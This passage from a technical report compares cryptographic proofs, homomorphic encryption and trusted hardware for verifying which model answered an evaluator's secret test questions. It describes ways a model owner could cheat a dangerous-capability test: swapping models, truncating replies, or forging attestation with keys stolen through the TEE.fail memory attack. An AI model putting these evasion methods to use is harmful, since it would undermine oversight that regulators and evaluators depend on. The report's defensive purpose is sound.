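On the question (5, 3), the first set gives 44 and the second gives −36, for a total of 8. The owner commits to both sets and sends both encrypted results. The evaluator picks one set at random, sees its numbers and repeats the homomorphic computation to check that set's ciphertext. One set alone reveals nothing about the model if the owner drew it at random from all the numbers below the modulus.

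An owner who falsifies one result has a 50% chance of being caught, so the chance of escaping detection in all 128 rounds, each with fresh shares, is 1 in 2^128. The evaluator makes this check before decrypting anything.

According to Huth and colleagues, Fherret requires the owner to run 4λ homomorphic evaluations of random functions and the evaluator to run 2λ, or 512 and 256 with the usual λ = 128. Each side can run its evaluations in parallel, so with enough machines it would need only about as long as a single evaluation takes. The amount of data is proportional to the size of the function times √(2λ), which is 16 for λ = 128.

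This overhead is much more manageable for a small function than for a language model. If one evaluation took 366 seconds, as the encrypted Llama prompt did, the evaluator would need 26 hours of computing to check one answer. Sixteen copies of eight billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 256 gigabytes. The simple split also works only because each term in the one-layer model contains a single weight. In a deeper network, the weights of successive layers multiply each other, so the results from two separate shares no longer add up to the right answer.

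### Convincing a third party

When the proof is encrypted, the evaluator has to decrypt it before learning whether the owner was honest. Cheon and Jang point out that such proofs therefore fail to prevent attacks that exploit decryption errors. For example, the owner can return an honest answer but add an error to one ciphertext in the proof, chosen so that it rounds away for some keys and not for others. The owner then learns something about the key from whether the evaluator accepts the proof.

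An evaluator that reports to a regulator can't keep the verdict secret. It can limit what the verdict leaks by asking for one proof for the whole test, announcing a single verdict and never using the key again. Gama and colleagues also advise against reusing a key when the server has a reason to cheat.

The regulator can't check the proof without the key. If the evaluator wrongly says that a proof failed, the owner can't show anyone that it was valid. If the proof were publicly verifiable and over ciphertexts, the owner could publish it.

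Gama and colleagues' answer is a proof of decryption, in which the evaluator shows that the values it reveals really are what the ciphertexts contain. It first commits to its secret key. For the ciphertext (8147, 7837) from the honest run of the one-layer model, which decrypts to 8, the evaluator would prove that

7837 − 8147·s − 800 (mod 10,000)

is smaller than 50 in size for the committed key s, without revealing s or the result. Anyone can then check the opened values and the rest of the proof.

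A Fractal proof for a million constraints opens about 2,900 ciphertexts on average. Proving the decryption of 4,096 ciphertexts one by one took almost an hour on a single thread. Gama and colleagues instead combine all the ciphertexts with random multipliers and prove one decryption. If any revealed value were wrong, the combined value would almost certainly be wrong too. This takes less than two seconds, and the proof of decryption is 12 to 13 kilobytes. Unlike the blind Fractal prover, this part has a working implementation.

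The remedy depends on the evaluator's cooperation, and the owner learns from the published proof that the ciphertexts decrypted properly. In Gama and colleagues' construction, the outsider checks the proof against a plain-text statement, so including the questions in that statement would make them public. The evaluator could include only the answers or the score and treat the questions as hidden values. The regulator would then know that the model gave those answers to some set of questions, but would need a commitment to the questions to know that they were the agreed ones. Cascudo and colleagues' alternative, a zero-knowledge proof that the evaluator ran the whole check correctly, also needs such a commitment.

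The restriction to exact schemes may matter most for neural networks. In the example with the two lines, an error of 1 in the hidden 64 changes y(10) by 9 and y(57) by 56. The evaluator therefore can't tell a tiny rounding error from a lie, or allow for one without allowing for the other. CKKS produces such errors in every computation, and Cascudo and colleagues rule it out for this kind of proof, as do Aranha and colleagues.

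An owner who normally uses CKKS would have to convert the model to whole numbers for BGV or BFV. These schemes have no fast way to round encrypted values, so the numbers keep growing. A 16-bit value grows to 32 bits after one squaring and 64 after two, which leaves no room below the 64-bit prime on which Gama and colleagues' field is built. The test would score the whole-number model, so a regulator would need evidence that this model behaves like the deployed one.

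### The two approaches compared

| | Proof over ciphertexts | Proof under encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Schemes | CKKS, BGV and BFV; TFHE bootstrapping | BGV, BFV and GBFV; TFHE with restrictions; not CKKS |
| Ciphertext maintenance | The owner has to prove it | Nothing to prove |
| Who can check | Anyone, in the publicly verifiable designs | The key holder; others only with a further proof from the key holder |
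| When | Before decryption | After decrypting the proof |
| Private weights | Cascudo and colleagues allow them as committed inputs but have not yet built the zero-knowledge version | Aranha and colleagues allow them if the encryption has circuit privacy, but timed only FRI |

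## Cheaper arrangements that give up part of the secrecy

Nobody has reported either kind of proof for an encrypted run of a full language model. The two sides can get usable evidence much sooner if they drop one requirement. The evaluator can let the owner read the questions, the owner can publish the weights, or both can agree to trust a chip maker.

### Letting the owner read the questions

If the evaluator gives up the secrecy of the test and leaves the questions unencrypted, the owner only has to prove an ordinary run of the model, with no noise or ciphertext maintenance. The weights stay secret, and each proof still shows that the committed model gave the answer.

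The owner can save the questions and train later models on them, so the evaluator should use each question only once. During the test, the owner can recognise a question's topic, such as viruses, but the commitment prevents them from switching to another model to answer it. They also can't add hidden instructions, because the evaluator checks the proof against the exact input it sent.

The main example is FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) lists independent evaluators among FlashProve's intended users, since they could confirm that they are testing the same model customers get.

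### How FlashProve works

A proof needs a function with only one right result for each input. Deployed language models don't compute such a function, because they use floating-point numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 after each addition, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that results change with the GPU software and the number of requests processed together, and that one changed token can alter every token after it.

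FlashProve therefore proves the computation of an integer version of the model, which rounds by fixed rules and uses look-up tables in place of the nonlinear functions. For the test on Llama 4 Maverick, the team made this version from 4-bit weights that someone else had published.

Before it answers any requests, the provider encodes the integer weights with an error-correcting code and publishes a commitment to them. This took about 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick, and each customer downloads about 6.5 megabytes once. Every batch of proofs opens some positions in the encoded weights, and the random values that mask these positions can hide only a limited number of them, so each commitment works for a limited number of batches. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, which at 24 requests per batch agrees with Pogorelec's figure of roughly 16 million requests.

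The provider then handles each request as follows:

1. It answers as usual and saves the prompt and the reply.
2. Later, a GPU runs the integer model on the saved text and records every matrix product, rounding step and table look-up.
3. The provider commits to this record with Merkle trees and proves that it follows from the prompt, the committed weights and the agreed rules.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

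The proof relies on hash functions, which should also resist attacks by quantum computers. It hides the weights and the values inside the network but not the architecture.

Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts, a model made up partly of alternative sub-networks called experts. In each mixture layer, a small component called the router picks one of 128 experts for each token, and one more expert is always active. A token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights. FlashProve saves work by recording only the experts that ran. It also has to prove that the router chose correctly, or the provider could send tokens to the wrong expert. The proof doesn't reveal which expert ran.

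The weights take up about 232 gigabytes. According to 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, the prover can run on a single 80-gigabyte GPU because it keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and loads them onto the GPU a piece at a time.

### What FlashProve's speeds mean

FlashProve proves 110 tokens per second, even though one proof takes 58.8 seconds. It reaches this speed by proving many requests together, which lets them share the work of checking the committed weights. The table combines the speeds that Razzaq and 孙 report with the length of each request, 1,024 tokens.

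| Requests proved together | Total time | Time per request | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8 seconds | 58.8 seconds | 17.4 |
| 24 | about 223 seconds | 9.3 seconds | 110 |
| 64 | about 530 seconds | 8.3 seconds | 123 |

The developers warn that batches of 64 are unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory, so 24 is the practical size.

The 110 tokens include the prompt. In the main test, each proof confirmed only one token of output, the first one after the prompt, so a batch of 24 confirmed 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds. In another test, checking every token of saved replies took no measurable extra time. Counting only those reply tokens, the speed was about 39 per second, which is the more useful figure for an evaluator who wants proof of whole answers.

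The overhead of 70 to 95 times comes from a comparison of FlashProve with vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, running an 8-bit version of the same model on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving a batch of 24 took about 72 times as long as vLLM needed to process the same text, and about 94 times as long when vLLM was working at the heaviest load tested. The comparison covers only prefill, the stage in which a model processes existing text all at once. Generating a reply one token at a time uses a GPU less efficiently, so the overhead relative to a complete request should be lower.

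Each proof is 18.78 megabytes. Checking it takes 21 seconds on one processor thread and 17 seconds on 24 threads, so a customer gains little from a bigger computer. The only earlier proof for this model, by the open-source system VerInf, took 14.3 hours to produce for 1,000 tokens and another 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a small desktop machine, so hardware accounts for part of the difference.

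### What a FlashProve proof leaves open

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt. That is enough for a multiple-choice question with a short answer. But many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and FlashProve can't yet cover replies that long.

By default, a proof shows that the confirmed token had the highest score, a rule called greedy decoding. According to Solberg, the option that covers whole replies applies a looser rule, which leaves the owner some choice between tokens. Neither setting checks sampling, in which the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. This matters for safety tests because if a model refuses a harmful request nine times out of ten and complies once, greedy decoding would probably show only the refusal.

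The owner can also cut a reply short, and the proof is still valid for the part that remains. Some models begin with a sentence of refusal and then comply. If the owner removes everything after that first sentence, the reply looks safe. The evaluator could prevent this by accepting only replies whose last proved token is the model's end-of-text marker.

The integer model also differs from the 16-bit original. Solberg cites FlashProve's own measurements, in which the two models' top-scoring tokens differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If these differences were independent, a 100-token greedy reply from the original would match the integer model at every position less than one time in a thousand. An honest owner who answered with the original could therefore fail a strict check, so the owner should generate test answers with the integer model. Solberg notes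 that FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmarks, so it isn't clear how much the two models' scores would differ.

The cryptography itself has unusually strong support. The team proved the protocol's soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast verifier on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the developers don't promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the running code. An evaluator who uses the fast verifier is therefore relying on ordinary testing to show that the running code matches the Lean version.

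Providers produce these proofs after replying, so a customer may act on a forged reply before the check fails. The delay matters less to an evaluator, who can wait for all the proofs before publishing a score.

Anthropic also suggests using the system to prove unsuccessful attempts. A developer might show that a particular model spent at least a million tokens looking for a flaw in a piece of code and found none. An evaluator testing for dangerous abilities could ask for similar evidence that a low score followed a serious effort. At 110 tokens per second, proving a million tokens would take about two and a half hours. Under the present limit, though, those tokens would have to come from about 1,000 separate short attempts, which would be weak evidence about a model that needs a long session to solve a problem.

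### Sable, DeepProve and FlashProve-Next

Sable, by Tomer Solberg, proves a whole reply, including every token, the point where it stops and any random choices. The random choices depend on a number that the client supplies, so the owner can't keep rerunning the model until it happens to refuse. For example, if the model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the client's number leads to a draw of 0.62, the model has to choose the second token. On one workstation GPU, Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds, and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running Sable's integer version of the model. The proof for 4,096 tokens is about 141 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would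 leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits auditors of open models for now. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B also had 8.3% higher perplexity than the original, although integer versions of two newer models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also covers every generated token, and it uses zero-knowledge proofs. It proves that the finished reply is correct, because proving the generation process step by step would make the proof grow with the square of the reply's length or require it to model the computer's memory. The system proved about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, an old and small model, and 86 per minute for Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute. Checking takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds,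 much less than with FlashProve or Sable, but FlashProve handles a far larger model.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, tries to prove the floating-point computation that providers actually run, rather than an integer version of it. The provider commits to its weights, hidden instructions and sampling rule. After each reply, the prover recomputes randomly chosen pieces of the calculation and checks that every result is within the rounding error allowed for that step. In measurements on five models, covering more than 1.8 million blocks of matrix arithmetic, this check never rejected an honest result. But at the default settings, a provider can skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens in a reply, and still pass every time. Lowering this threshold from a half to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply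 the proving work by about 6.6. The published prover is also still slow, taking 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, at a weaker security setting than the main one.

That tolerance is reasonable against a provider who wants to save money, since replacing a few tokens saves almost nothing. It is much less suitable for a model test, because the owner may be willing to run the real model in full and then change the single token that holds the answer to a multiple-choice question. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

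### Publishing the weights

If the owner publishes the weights, their secrecy is permanently lost, but an evaluator with enough computers can run the model on the secret questions without help. Proofs matter only to an evaluator who has to rent hardware from somebody else. That evaluator can get proof that the public model gave the answers, and in one version of the arrangement the questions stay hidden too.

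*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the Llama model of the same name, describes such a system. It relies on the fact that a matrix product can take much less work to check than to compute. Suppose a server must multiply the vector x = (5, 3) by a public matrix M with rows (2, −1), (1, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The correct result is y = (7, 8, 15, 12).

In Freivalds' check, a standard randomised test, the client picks a random number for each row, say r = (4, 9, 2, 5). It multiplies each result by its row's number and adds the products, which gives 4·7 + 9·8 + 2·15 + 5·12 = 190. It then combines the rows of the matrix in the same way to get (23, 25), and 23·5 + 25·3 is also 190. If the server had returned 9 instead of 8, the first total would have been 199 and the two totals would not have matched.

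For a single vector, this saves no work, because combining all the rows takes as much work as the original multiplication. The client could combine only a few randomly chosen rows, but it would then usually miss a single falsified result. With 100 rows chosen out of 16,384, for example, it would catch one only about 0.6% of the time.

Merbaum and colleagues solve this with an error-correcting code, which spreads a change in one result over many positions. A polynomial shows the idea. Treat the four results as the coefficients of

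7 + 8X + 15X² + 12X³,

and work modulo 101. As with polynomial commitments, a false polynomial agrees with the true one at only a few points, here at most three. A check at one random point between 1 and 100 therefore exposes at least 97% of false results, and the client can repeat it at other points.

At X = 10, the polynomial's value is 53. Weighting the matrix rows by the same powers of 10 and adding them gives (9, 70), and 9·5 + 70·3 = 255, which is also 53 modulo 101. The row (9, 70) doesn't depend on the question, so anyone can calculate it and the rows for all other points in advance. During the test, the client only looks up one row and multiplies it by x. If the server returns 9 instead of 8, the polynomial's value becomes 63 and the check fails.

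Maverick uses a different code that is faster to compute. The server does the matrix products, and the client does everything else, including the nonlinear functions. This adds almost no work for the server, whereas FlashProve multiplies the server's work by 70 to 95.

If the client only wants verification, it sends the prompt unencrypted, and the server runs the whole model and streams back the matrix results. A laptop without a separate GPU generated 7 to 15 checked tokens per second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, and a desktop with a consumer GPU generated 24 to 33. Neither machine could have run the model alone. The system converts the weights to integers, which changed perplexity by at most 0.2%.

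To hide the questions as well, the client adds a random mask to each vector before sending it. With the mask (60, 80), the question (5, 3) becomes (65, 83). For the first row of the matrix, the server returns 2·65 − 83 = 47. The mask contributes 2·60 − 80 = 40, so the client subtracts 40 and gets the correct result, 7. Computing that contribution from scratch would again take as much work as the original product. Maverick therefore builds each mask from a few randomly chosen pieces whose products with the matrix are available in advance. The masks only look random, and their security depends on a standard cryptographic assumption, learning parity with noise.

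This protection is quick compared with FHE, but the client and server must exchange messages for every matrix product. If a model needed 300 products in a row for each token, a network delay of 10 milliseconds per exchange would add three seconds per token. Merbaum and colleagues therefore recommend the private version for machines in the same data centre, such as a trusted GPU that passes work to untrusted ones. In that setting, the private version generated tokens from a 72-billion-parameter model 10 to 12 times as fast as MOSAIC, another recent system, which doesn't check the results. This comparison excludes the time to prepare the masks.

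Careless reuse of such material can expose the questions. In Slalom, an earlier system, the client reuses a secret random combination of the matrix rows, which gradually leaks over many queries. *Slalom at the Carnival* reduced the work of preparing masks by deriving them from a shared public structure. Merbaum and colleagues found that one version reveals information about the client's inputs, contrary to its security claim.

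None of this works if the weights must stay secret. The client needs rows of the encoded matrix for its checks, and those rows are combinations of the weights. The client also sees the input and output of every matrix product. In the example, the input (1, 0) would reveal the first column of the matrix. The client can work out a matrix with 8,192 columns from 8,192 independent inputs, and each token in a prompt supplies one. A few long questions would be enough to copy the layer exactly.

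### Trusting a chip maker

In the third arrangement, the owner runs the homomorphic computation inside a TEE, and the chip certifies which program ran. The questions stay encrypted and the weights stay private, but the guarantee no longer rests only on mathematics, because both sides must trust the company that designed the chip. Viand and colleagues considered this combination in their 2023 comparison of ways to make FHE verifiable.

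A test could work like this:

1. The two sides agree on a program that performs the homomorphic evaluation, and each computes the program's hash.
2. The owner publishes the commitment C and starts the program inside the TEE.
3. The program reads the weights and checks that they match C. It then computes the encrypted answer c_y from the encrypted question c_x.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the program's hash, C, and the hashes of c_x and c_y.
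5. The evaluator checks the signature and all the values in the report, and only then decrypts the answer.

The program can use an ordinary hash as the commitment, because the TEE runs it at nearly normal speed and nobody has to prove the bit operations. It can also read the deployed file and convert the weights itself, which solves the encoding problem without a separate proof.

The TEE only has to guarantee that nobody altered the program or its data. Unlike in the August 2026 pilot with Gemini, it doesn't need to keep anything secret from the owner, who already has the weights and sees the questions only as ciphertexts. The system in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* uses this difference by storing the signing key in a separate security chip, so spying on the main processor reveals nothing useful. The prototype added about 3% to the time of the homomorphic evaluation, while cryptographic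 proofs multiply it many times over. The evaluation is still as slow as any other FHE computation.

The signature is only as trustworthy as the protection of the signing key. According to Song, the evaluator has to trust the maker's root keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are indirect signals, such as timing or memory traffic, that reveal what a chip is doing.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The processors always encrypted the same value at the same memory address the same way, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys. They recovered the keys that up-to-date Intel servers use to sign attestation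 reports. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for a program that never ran. The researchers also showed how to use a stolen key to make a GPU appear to be running in Nvidia's protected mode when it wasn't. Intel and AMD consider attacks that require physical access to be outside the scope of their protections.

A model owner who runs the test in its own building has that access. If it extracts a signing key, it can answer with any model and produce a report that looks valid. The questions remain encrypted at first, whereas the same kind of attack on an ordinary TEE could expose them directly. But the owner can also attach valid signatures to malformed ciphertexts, so the evaluator still needs the precautions against key recovery described earlier.

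Putting the server in a neutral data centre makes it harder for the owner to tamper with it. But the owner's weights then sit on someone else's machine, so the TEE has to keep them secret after all, and the data centre's operator could attack the server's memory. The two sides have to decide which risk to accept. If the server stays with the owner, inspectors or tamper-evident seals could provide some protection.

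The choice of chip can also limit what the evaluator can check. Song argues that attestation ties a test to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Google does have an attested system for TPUs, but it compares each machine's report with "internal reference values", according to a November 2025 technical brief quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. An outside evaluator would need those values and a way to confirm that they belong to the agreed program.

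The evaluator could also ask for a second run on another maker's chip and compare the results. Homomorphic evaluation is exact arithmetic on ciphertexts, so two machines that run the same program on the same inputs should return identical ciphertexts, as long as they use the same random values for noise flooding. This would double the computation, but the owner would have to defeat both chips to forge an answer. TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD processors, so the second chip would help most in a building the owner doesn't control.

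## Estimating the cost and choosing an arrangement

Depending on the model and the evidence the evaluator wants, a test can take hours or years of computing. The two sides should therefore estimate the total time before they agree on an arrangement:

T = n·t·s + P + V + D/b

The first term, nts, is the time to run the model, where n is the number of questions, t is the time to answer one unencrypted question, and s is the slowdown from FHE, which is 1 if the owner can read the questions. P is the time to produce the proofs and V is the time to check them. D/b is the time to send the data, where D is the amount of data and b is the speed of the network. The total is lower if some steps overlap, for example if the owner starts proving the first answers while still computing the rest.

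There is no reliable general figure for P. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead of a SNARK at 1,000 times or more, whereas FlashProve's is 70 to 95 times. The estimate should use measurements of the proof system the owner will run.

### What FHE takes without a proof

Three recent systems provide base figures for transformers, the type of network behind language models. None of these times includes a proof.

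*MOAI* (2026) reports on BERT, an older language model that classifies text and has about 110 million weights. *Cachemir* (2026) and the implementation by Fan and colleagues run Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights.

| System | Model | Work measured | Time on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOAI | BERT | One input of up to 128 tokens | 2.36 minutes |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One prompt of 128 tokens | 6.1 minutes |
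| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B | One generated token | 1.61 minutes |

The BERT figure is an average over 256 inputs that share the same ciphertexts. The whole batch takes about ten hours, and a test of only ten questions would take nearly as long, because leaving slots empty doesn't reduce the computation. On an ordinary processor, the average rises to 9.6 minutes per input.

Cachemir gets much of its speed from a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. The cache alone made generation 28 to 39 times faster.

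The Llama prompt also gives a rough value for the slowdown, s. Each token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, so 128 tokens take about 2 trillion operations. A GPU that performs 200 trillion operations a second would finish in about 0.01 seconds without encryption. Under FHE the prompt took 366 seconds, so s is about 36,000.

If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 70 billion weights would need about 53 minutes per prompt. Estimating one system's time from another's is less reliable. BERT has about one seventieth as many weights as Llama-3-8B, but MOAI took more than a third as long per input on BERT as the other system took on Llama-3-8B.

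### A test of 1,000 short questions

Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 multiple-choice questions of up to 128 tokens each, and the model answers each with a single token or category.

With FHE alone, BERT needs four batches of 256, which take about 40 hours on one GPU. Llama-3-8B needs 1,000 · 366 seconds, or about 102 hours (4.2 days). Because the questions are independent, fifty GPUs could finish the Llama run in about two hours. If each further token takes 1.61 minutes, ten-token answers add 1,000 · 9 · 1.61 minutes, or about ten days on one GPU.

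The data transfer is small by comparison. Llama-3-8B represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so a 128-token question fills 16 ciphertexts with 32,768 slots each. With a 600-bit modulus, each ciphertext takes about 10 megabytes and the whole test about 157 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in 21 minutes. The evaluator also sends the evaluation keys, but only once per session.

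The best starting point for estimating FHE with a proof over ciphertexts is the largest network that Cascudo and colleagues tested. Its range proof and layer-by-layer arithmetic together take about 376 seconds on one thread for 192 ciphertext multiplications, or about two seconds each.

BERT has far more multiplications. If each ciphertext holds one feature of every token in all 256 questions, each of BERT's 12 layers produces at least:

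- 12 · 128 = 1,536 ciphertexts of attention scores, which determine how strongly the tokens influence each other
- 12 · 64 = 768 ciphertexts that combine the tokens according to those scores
- 3,072 ciphertexts that go through a nonlinear function

Each of the first two groups is a sum of many products, but the owner can add the products before doing any maintenance. Counting one slow multiplication per ciphertext gives 5,376 per layer and 64,512 for the model. At two seconds each, the proof for one batch takes 36 hours on one thread, and the proofs for all four batches take six days.

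The six-day estimate still assumes the small ciphertexts of the original experiment, which have 8,192 coefficients and a modulus made of three primes. BERT's ciphertexts would have 65,536 coefficients. If their modulus had 30 primes, they would contain 80 times as much data. If proving time grew in proportion, the proof would take about 480 days on one thread, or ten days on 48 threads that share the work perfectly.

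Even ten days is optimistic, because a nonlinear function usually takes several multiplications. With ten multiplications for each of the 3,072 ciphertexts, the estimate rises to two months. It also leaves out memory and rotations, which need a maintenance step much like relinearisation.

The most important omission from the estimate is bootstrapping, which BERT needs at these ciphertext sizes and no published CKKS proof covers. Hiding the weights would also add time, but nobody has measured how much. The estimate is therefore a minimum, and the system it describes does not exist yet.

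If the prompts can be readable, the owner can use FlashProve on the far larger Llama 4 Maverick. Proving a batch of 24 requests takes about 223 seconds on one H100 GPU, so 1,000 questions in 42 batches take about 2.6 hours. Proving them one at a time takes 58.8 seconds each, or 16.3 hours in total. These times are for requests of 1,024 tokens, so shorter questions should take less time. According to Razzaq, the machine also needs 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of main memory.

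If each question has its own proof, the evaluator downloads 18.8 gigabytes and needs 5.8 hours (1,000 × 21 seconds) to check all the proofs on one thread, which is longer than the batched proving time. But the proofs are independent, so 24 threads checking different proofs could finish in about 15 minutes.

| | FHE alone | FHE with a proof over ciphertexts | Readable prompts with a plaintext proof |
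|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT | BERT | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Weights | 110 million | 110 million | 400 billion |
| Running the model | 40 hours on one GPU | About 48 hours, with the proof-friendly version of CKKS | Very little |
| Proving | None | More than ten days on 48 threads, without bootstrapping or hidden weights | 2.6 hours in batches or 16.3 hours singly, on one GPU |
| Checking | None | Not measured | 5.8 hours on one thread |

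At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, running BERT under FHE would cost about $120 and running Llama-3-8B about $300. The batched FlashProve run would cost about $10, including the 39 minutes needed to commit to the weights.

### Paying for fewer proofs

As with challenges to a deployed model, the evaluator can ask for proofs of a random sample of answers once the owner has fixed all of them. If the owner falsified a fraction p of the answers, k random proofs catch at least one with probability

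1 − (1 − p)^k.

For example, if the owner changed 50 of the 1,000 answers, p is 0.05, and 60 proofs have a 95% chance of exposing the change. If the owner changed only ten, the chance falls to 45%, and the evaluator would need about 300 proofs to reach 95%. Changing ten answers can move the score by at most one percentage point, but that could determine whether a model near the pass mark passes.

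The same idea appears in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for checking AI computations between parties that distrust each other. Devices on the network record the traffic, and the operator commits to the records. Inspectors then check a random sample on isolated computers. Zero-knowledge proofs remain a second option in case they become good enough.

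Sampling saves little with FlashProve, since even the full test takes only 2.6 hours. It would save much more under FHE, but the questions are packed in batches of 256 that share ciphertexts, so proving one question takes as much work as proving its whole batch. If the evaluator has only one of the four batches proved, chosen at random, an owner who cheats in a single batch has a 75% chance of escaping detection and could have changed up to 256 answers. The evaluator would also have to decrypt the other three batches without a proof.

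Anchuri and colleagues sample within a single run. The procedure is for a model whose weights the client can look up:

1. The server commits to all the values inside the network.
2. The client picks one output value at random, asks for the values that feed into it, and recomputes it with the correct weights.
3. The client picks one of those values at random and checks it in the same way, continuing back to the question.

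Following a path works better than checking isolated values, because a substitute model's values usually look wrong only in the later layers. The server's extra computing time drops from minutes to milliseconds. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the check detected every substitute that behaved very differently from the original model.

The formal guarantee covers only such models, and a smaller falsification could be much harder to detect. Suppose the owner falsifies one of 4,096 values in a layer and computes everything after it correctly. If the client picks uniformly at random among those values, a path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through the faulty step. The opened values also reveal information about the model, so this version doesn't suit models whose weights must stay secret.

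Proving only some layers also saves work, but if the evaluator announces them in advance, the owner can cheat in the others. In the example where a second step squares the one-layer model's output, the true results for (5, 3) are 8 and then 64. An owner who has to prove only the squaring can start from 3 instead of 8 and return 9 with a valid proof.

It is safer for the evaluator to choose the layers at random after the owner has committed to all the intermediate ciphertexts. With proofs for 8 of 32 layers, the evaluator has a 25% chance of catching an owner who falsifies one layer for one answer. If the owner does this for ten separately encrypted answers and the evaluator draws new layers for each, the chance of catching at least one falsification rises to 94%. The method can therefore expose an attempt to raise the whole score, but it offers little protection for a single important answer.

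The two sides can also test a smaller model. Going from 70 billion weights to eight billion would cut the estimated time per prompt from 53 minutes to six, and every answer can still have a full proof. But the score is weak evidence about the larger model, which may have abilities that the smaller one lacks. An owner who wants a low score on dangerous capabilities would therefore have good reason to suggest the smaller model. A small model is more useful for rehearsing the procedure.

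### Missing checks in the proof

Removing checks that repeat what others already guarantee can also shorten a proof without weakening its security. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, built a tool that does this for neural-network proofs from two widely used programs, EZKL and zkml. These programs convert each operation of a network into constraints separately, so each operation comes with all the checks it would need on its own, even if a neighbouring operation already includes the same ones.

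The tool removed 25.5% of the constraints on average and cut proving time by 33.4%. In the best cases, the reductions were 48.7% and 72.8%. Existing optimisers, which analyse only the form of the constraints, removed at most 0.4%.

Removing too much from a circuit, the full list of constraints, is dangerous because a proof shows only that the owner has values that satisfy the constraints. Suppose a circuit has to check that a number lies between −99 and 99. It can write the number as a sign times a two-digit number, so that −37 becomes −1 · (3·10 + 7). The circuit must also check that the sign is 1 or −1. Without that check, the owner could use 20 as the "sign" and pass off 20 · (3·10 + 7) = 740 as a number in range.

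Removing two checks together can be unsafe even if either could be removed alone. If x + y = 10 and x lies between 0 and 10, then y must lie in that range too, so checking x makes a check on y unnecessary, and vice versa. But if the designer removes both checks, the owner can use x = 50 and y = −40. Xue and colleagues' tool avoids this by recording which constraints support each conclusion and blocking any removal that relies on circular reasoning.

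Attackers have forged transactions by exploiting missing constraints in working systems outside machine learning. In a model test, a missing constraint would let the owner prove an answer that the model never gave. The evaluator could not tell from the proof, because the verifier would accept it. Proofs over ciphertexts probably carry a higher risk of missing constraints, because every relinearisation and rescaling depends on range checks.

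The evaluator should therefore have someone examine the circuit before the test. The examiner can take the values from a correct run, change them one at a time, and confirm that each change makes some constraint fail. This can find gaps but can't show that none remain, since an attacker may change many values together. A computer-checked proof of the circuit gives stronger evidence if it covers the version the owner runs.

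### Choosing an arrangement

The choice depends mainly on what must stay secret, who has to believe the result and which hardware they trust.

| What must stay secret | Who must be convinced | Trusted hardware | Arrangement | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone who may see the questions | None | Readable prompts with a plaintext proof | The owner can train later models on the questions |
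| Questions | The evaluator | The evaluator's own computers | Public weights, which the evaluator runs | Publication is permanent |
| Questions | The evaluator | None beyond a computer for checking | Public weights on a rented server, with masked inputs and randomised checks | Needs a very fast connection |
| Both | An evaluator who trusts the owner to follow the steps | None | FHE alone | The owner can answer with any model |
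| Both | Anyone who trusts the chip maker | A chip, for integrity only | FHE inside a TEE | Slow, and a stolen signing key allows false reports |
| Both | Anyone who trusts the chip maker | A chip, for integrity and secrecy | An ordinary TEE | A break-in can expose the questions or the weights |
| Both | The evaluator | None | FHE with a proof under encryption | Excludes CKKS, and nobody has reported it for a full language model |
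| Both | Regulators or the public | None | FHE with a proof over ciphertexts | Small networks only, and the version that hides the weights doesn't exist yet |

For a large language model with secret questions and secret weights, the ordinary TEE is the only option in the table fast enough for a long test. If the evaluator doesn't need to reuse most of the questions, it could split the test. The owner would answer those questions in readable form with plaintext proofs, and answer the few most sensitive ones inside a TEE. Both parts should use the same commitment to the weights.

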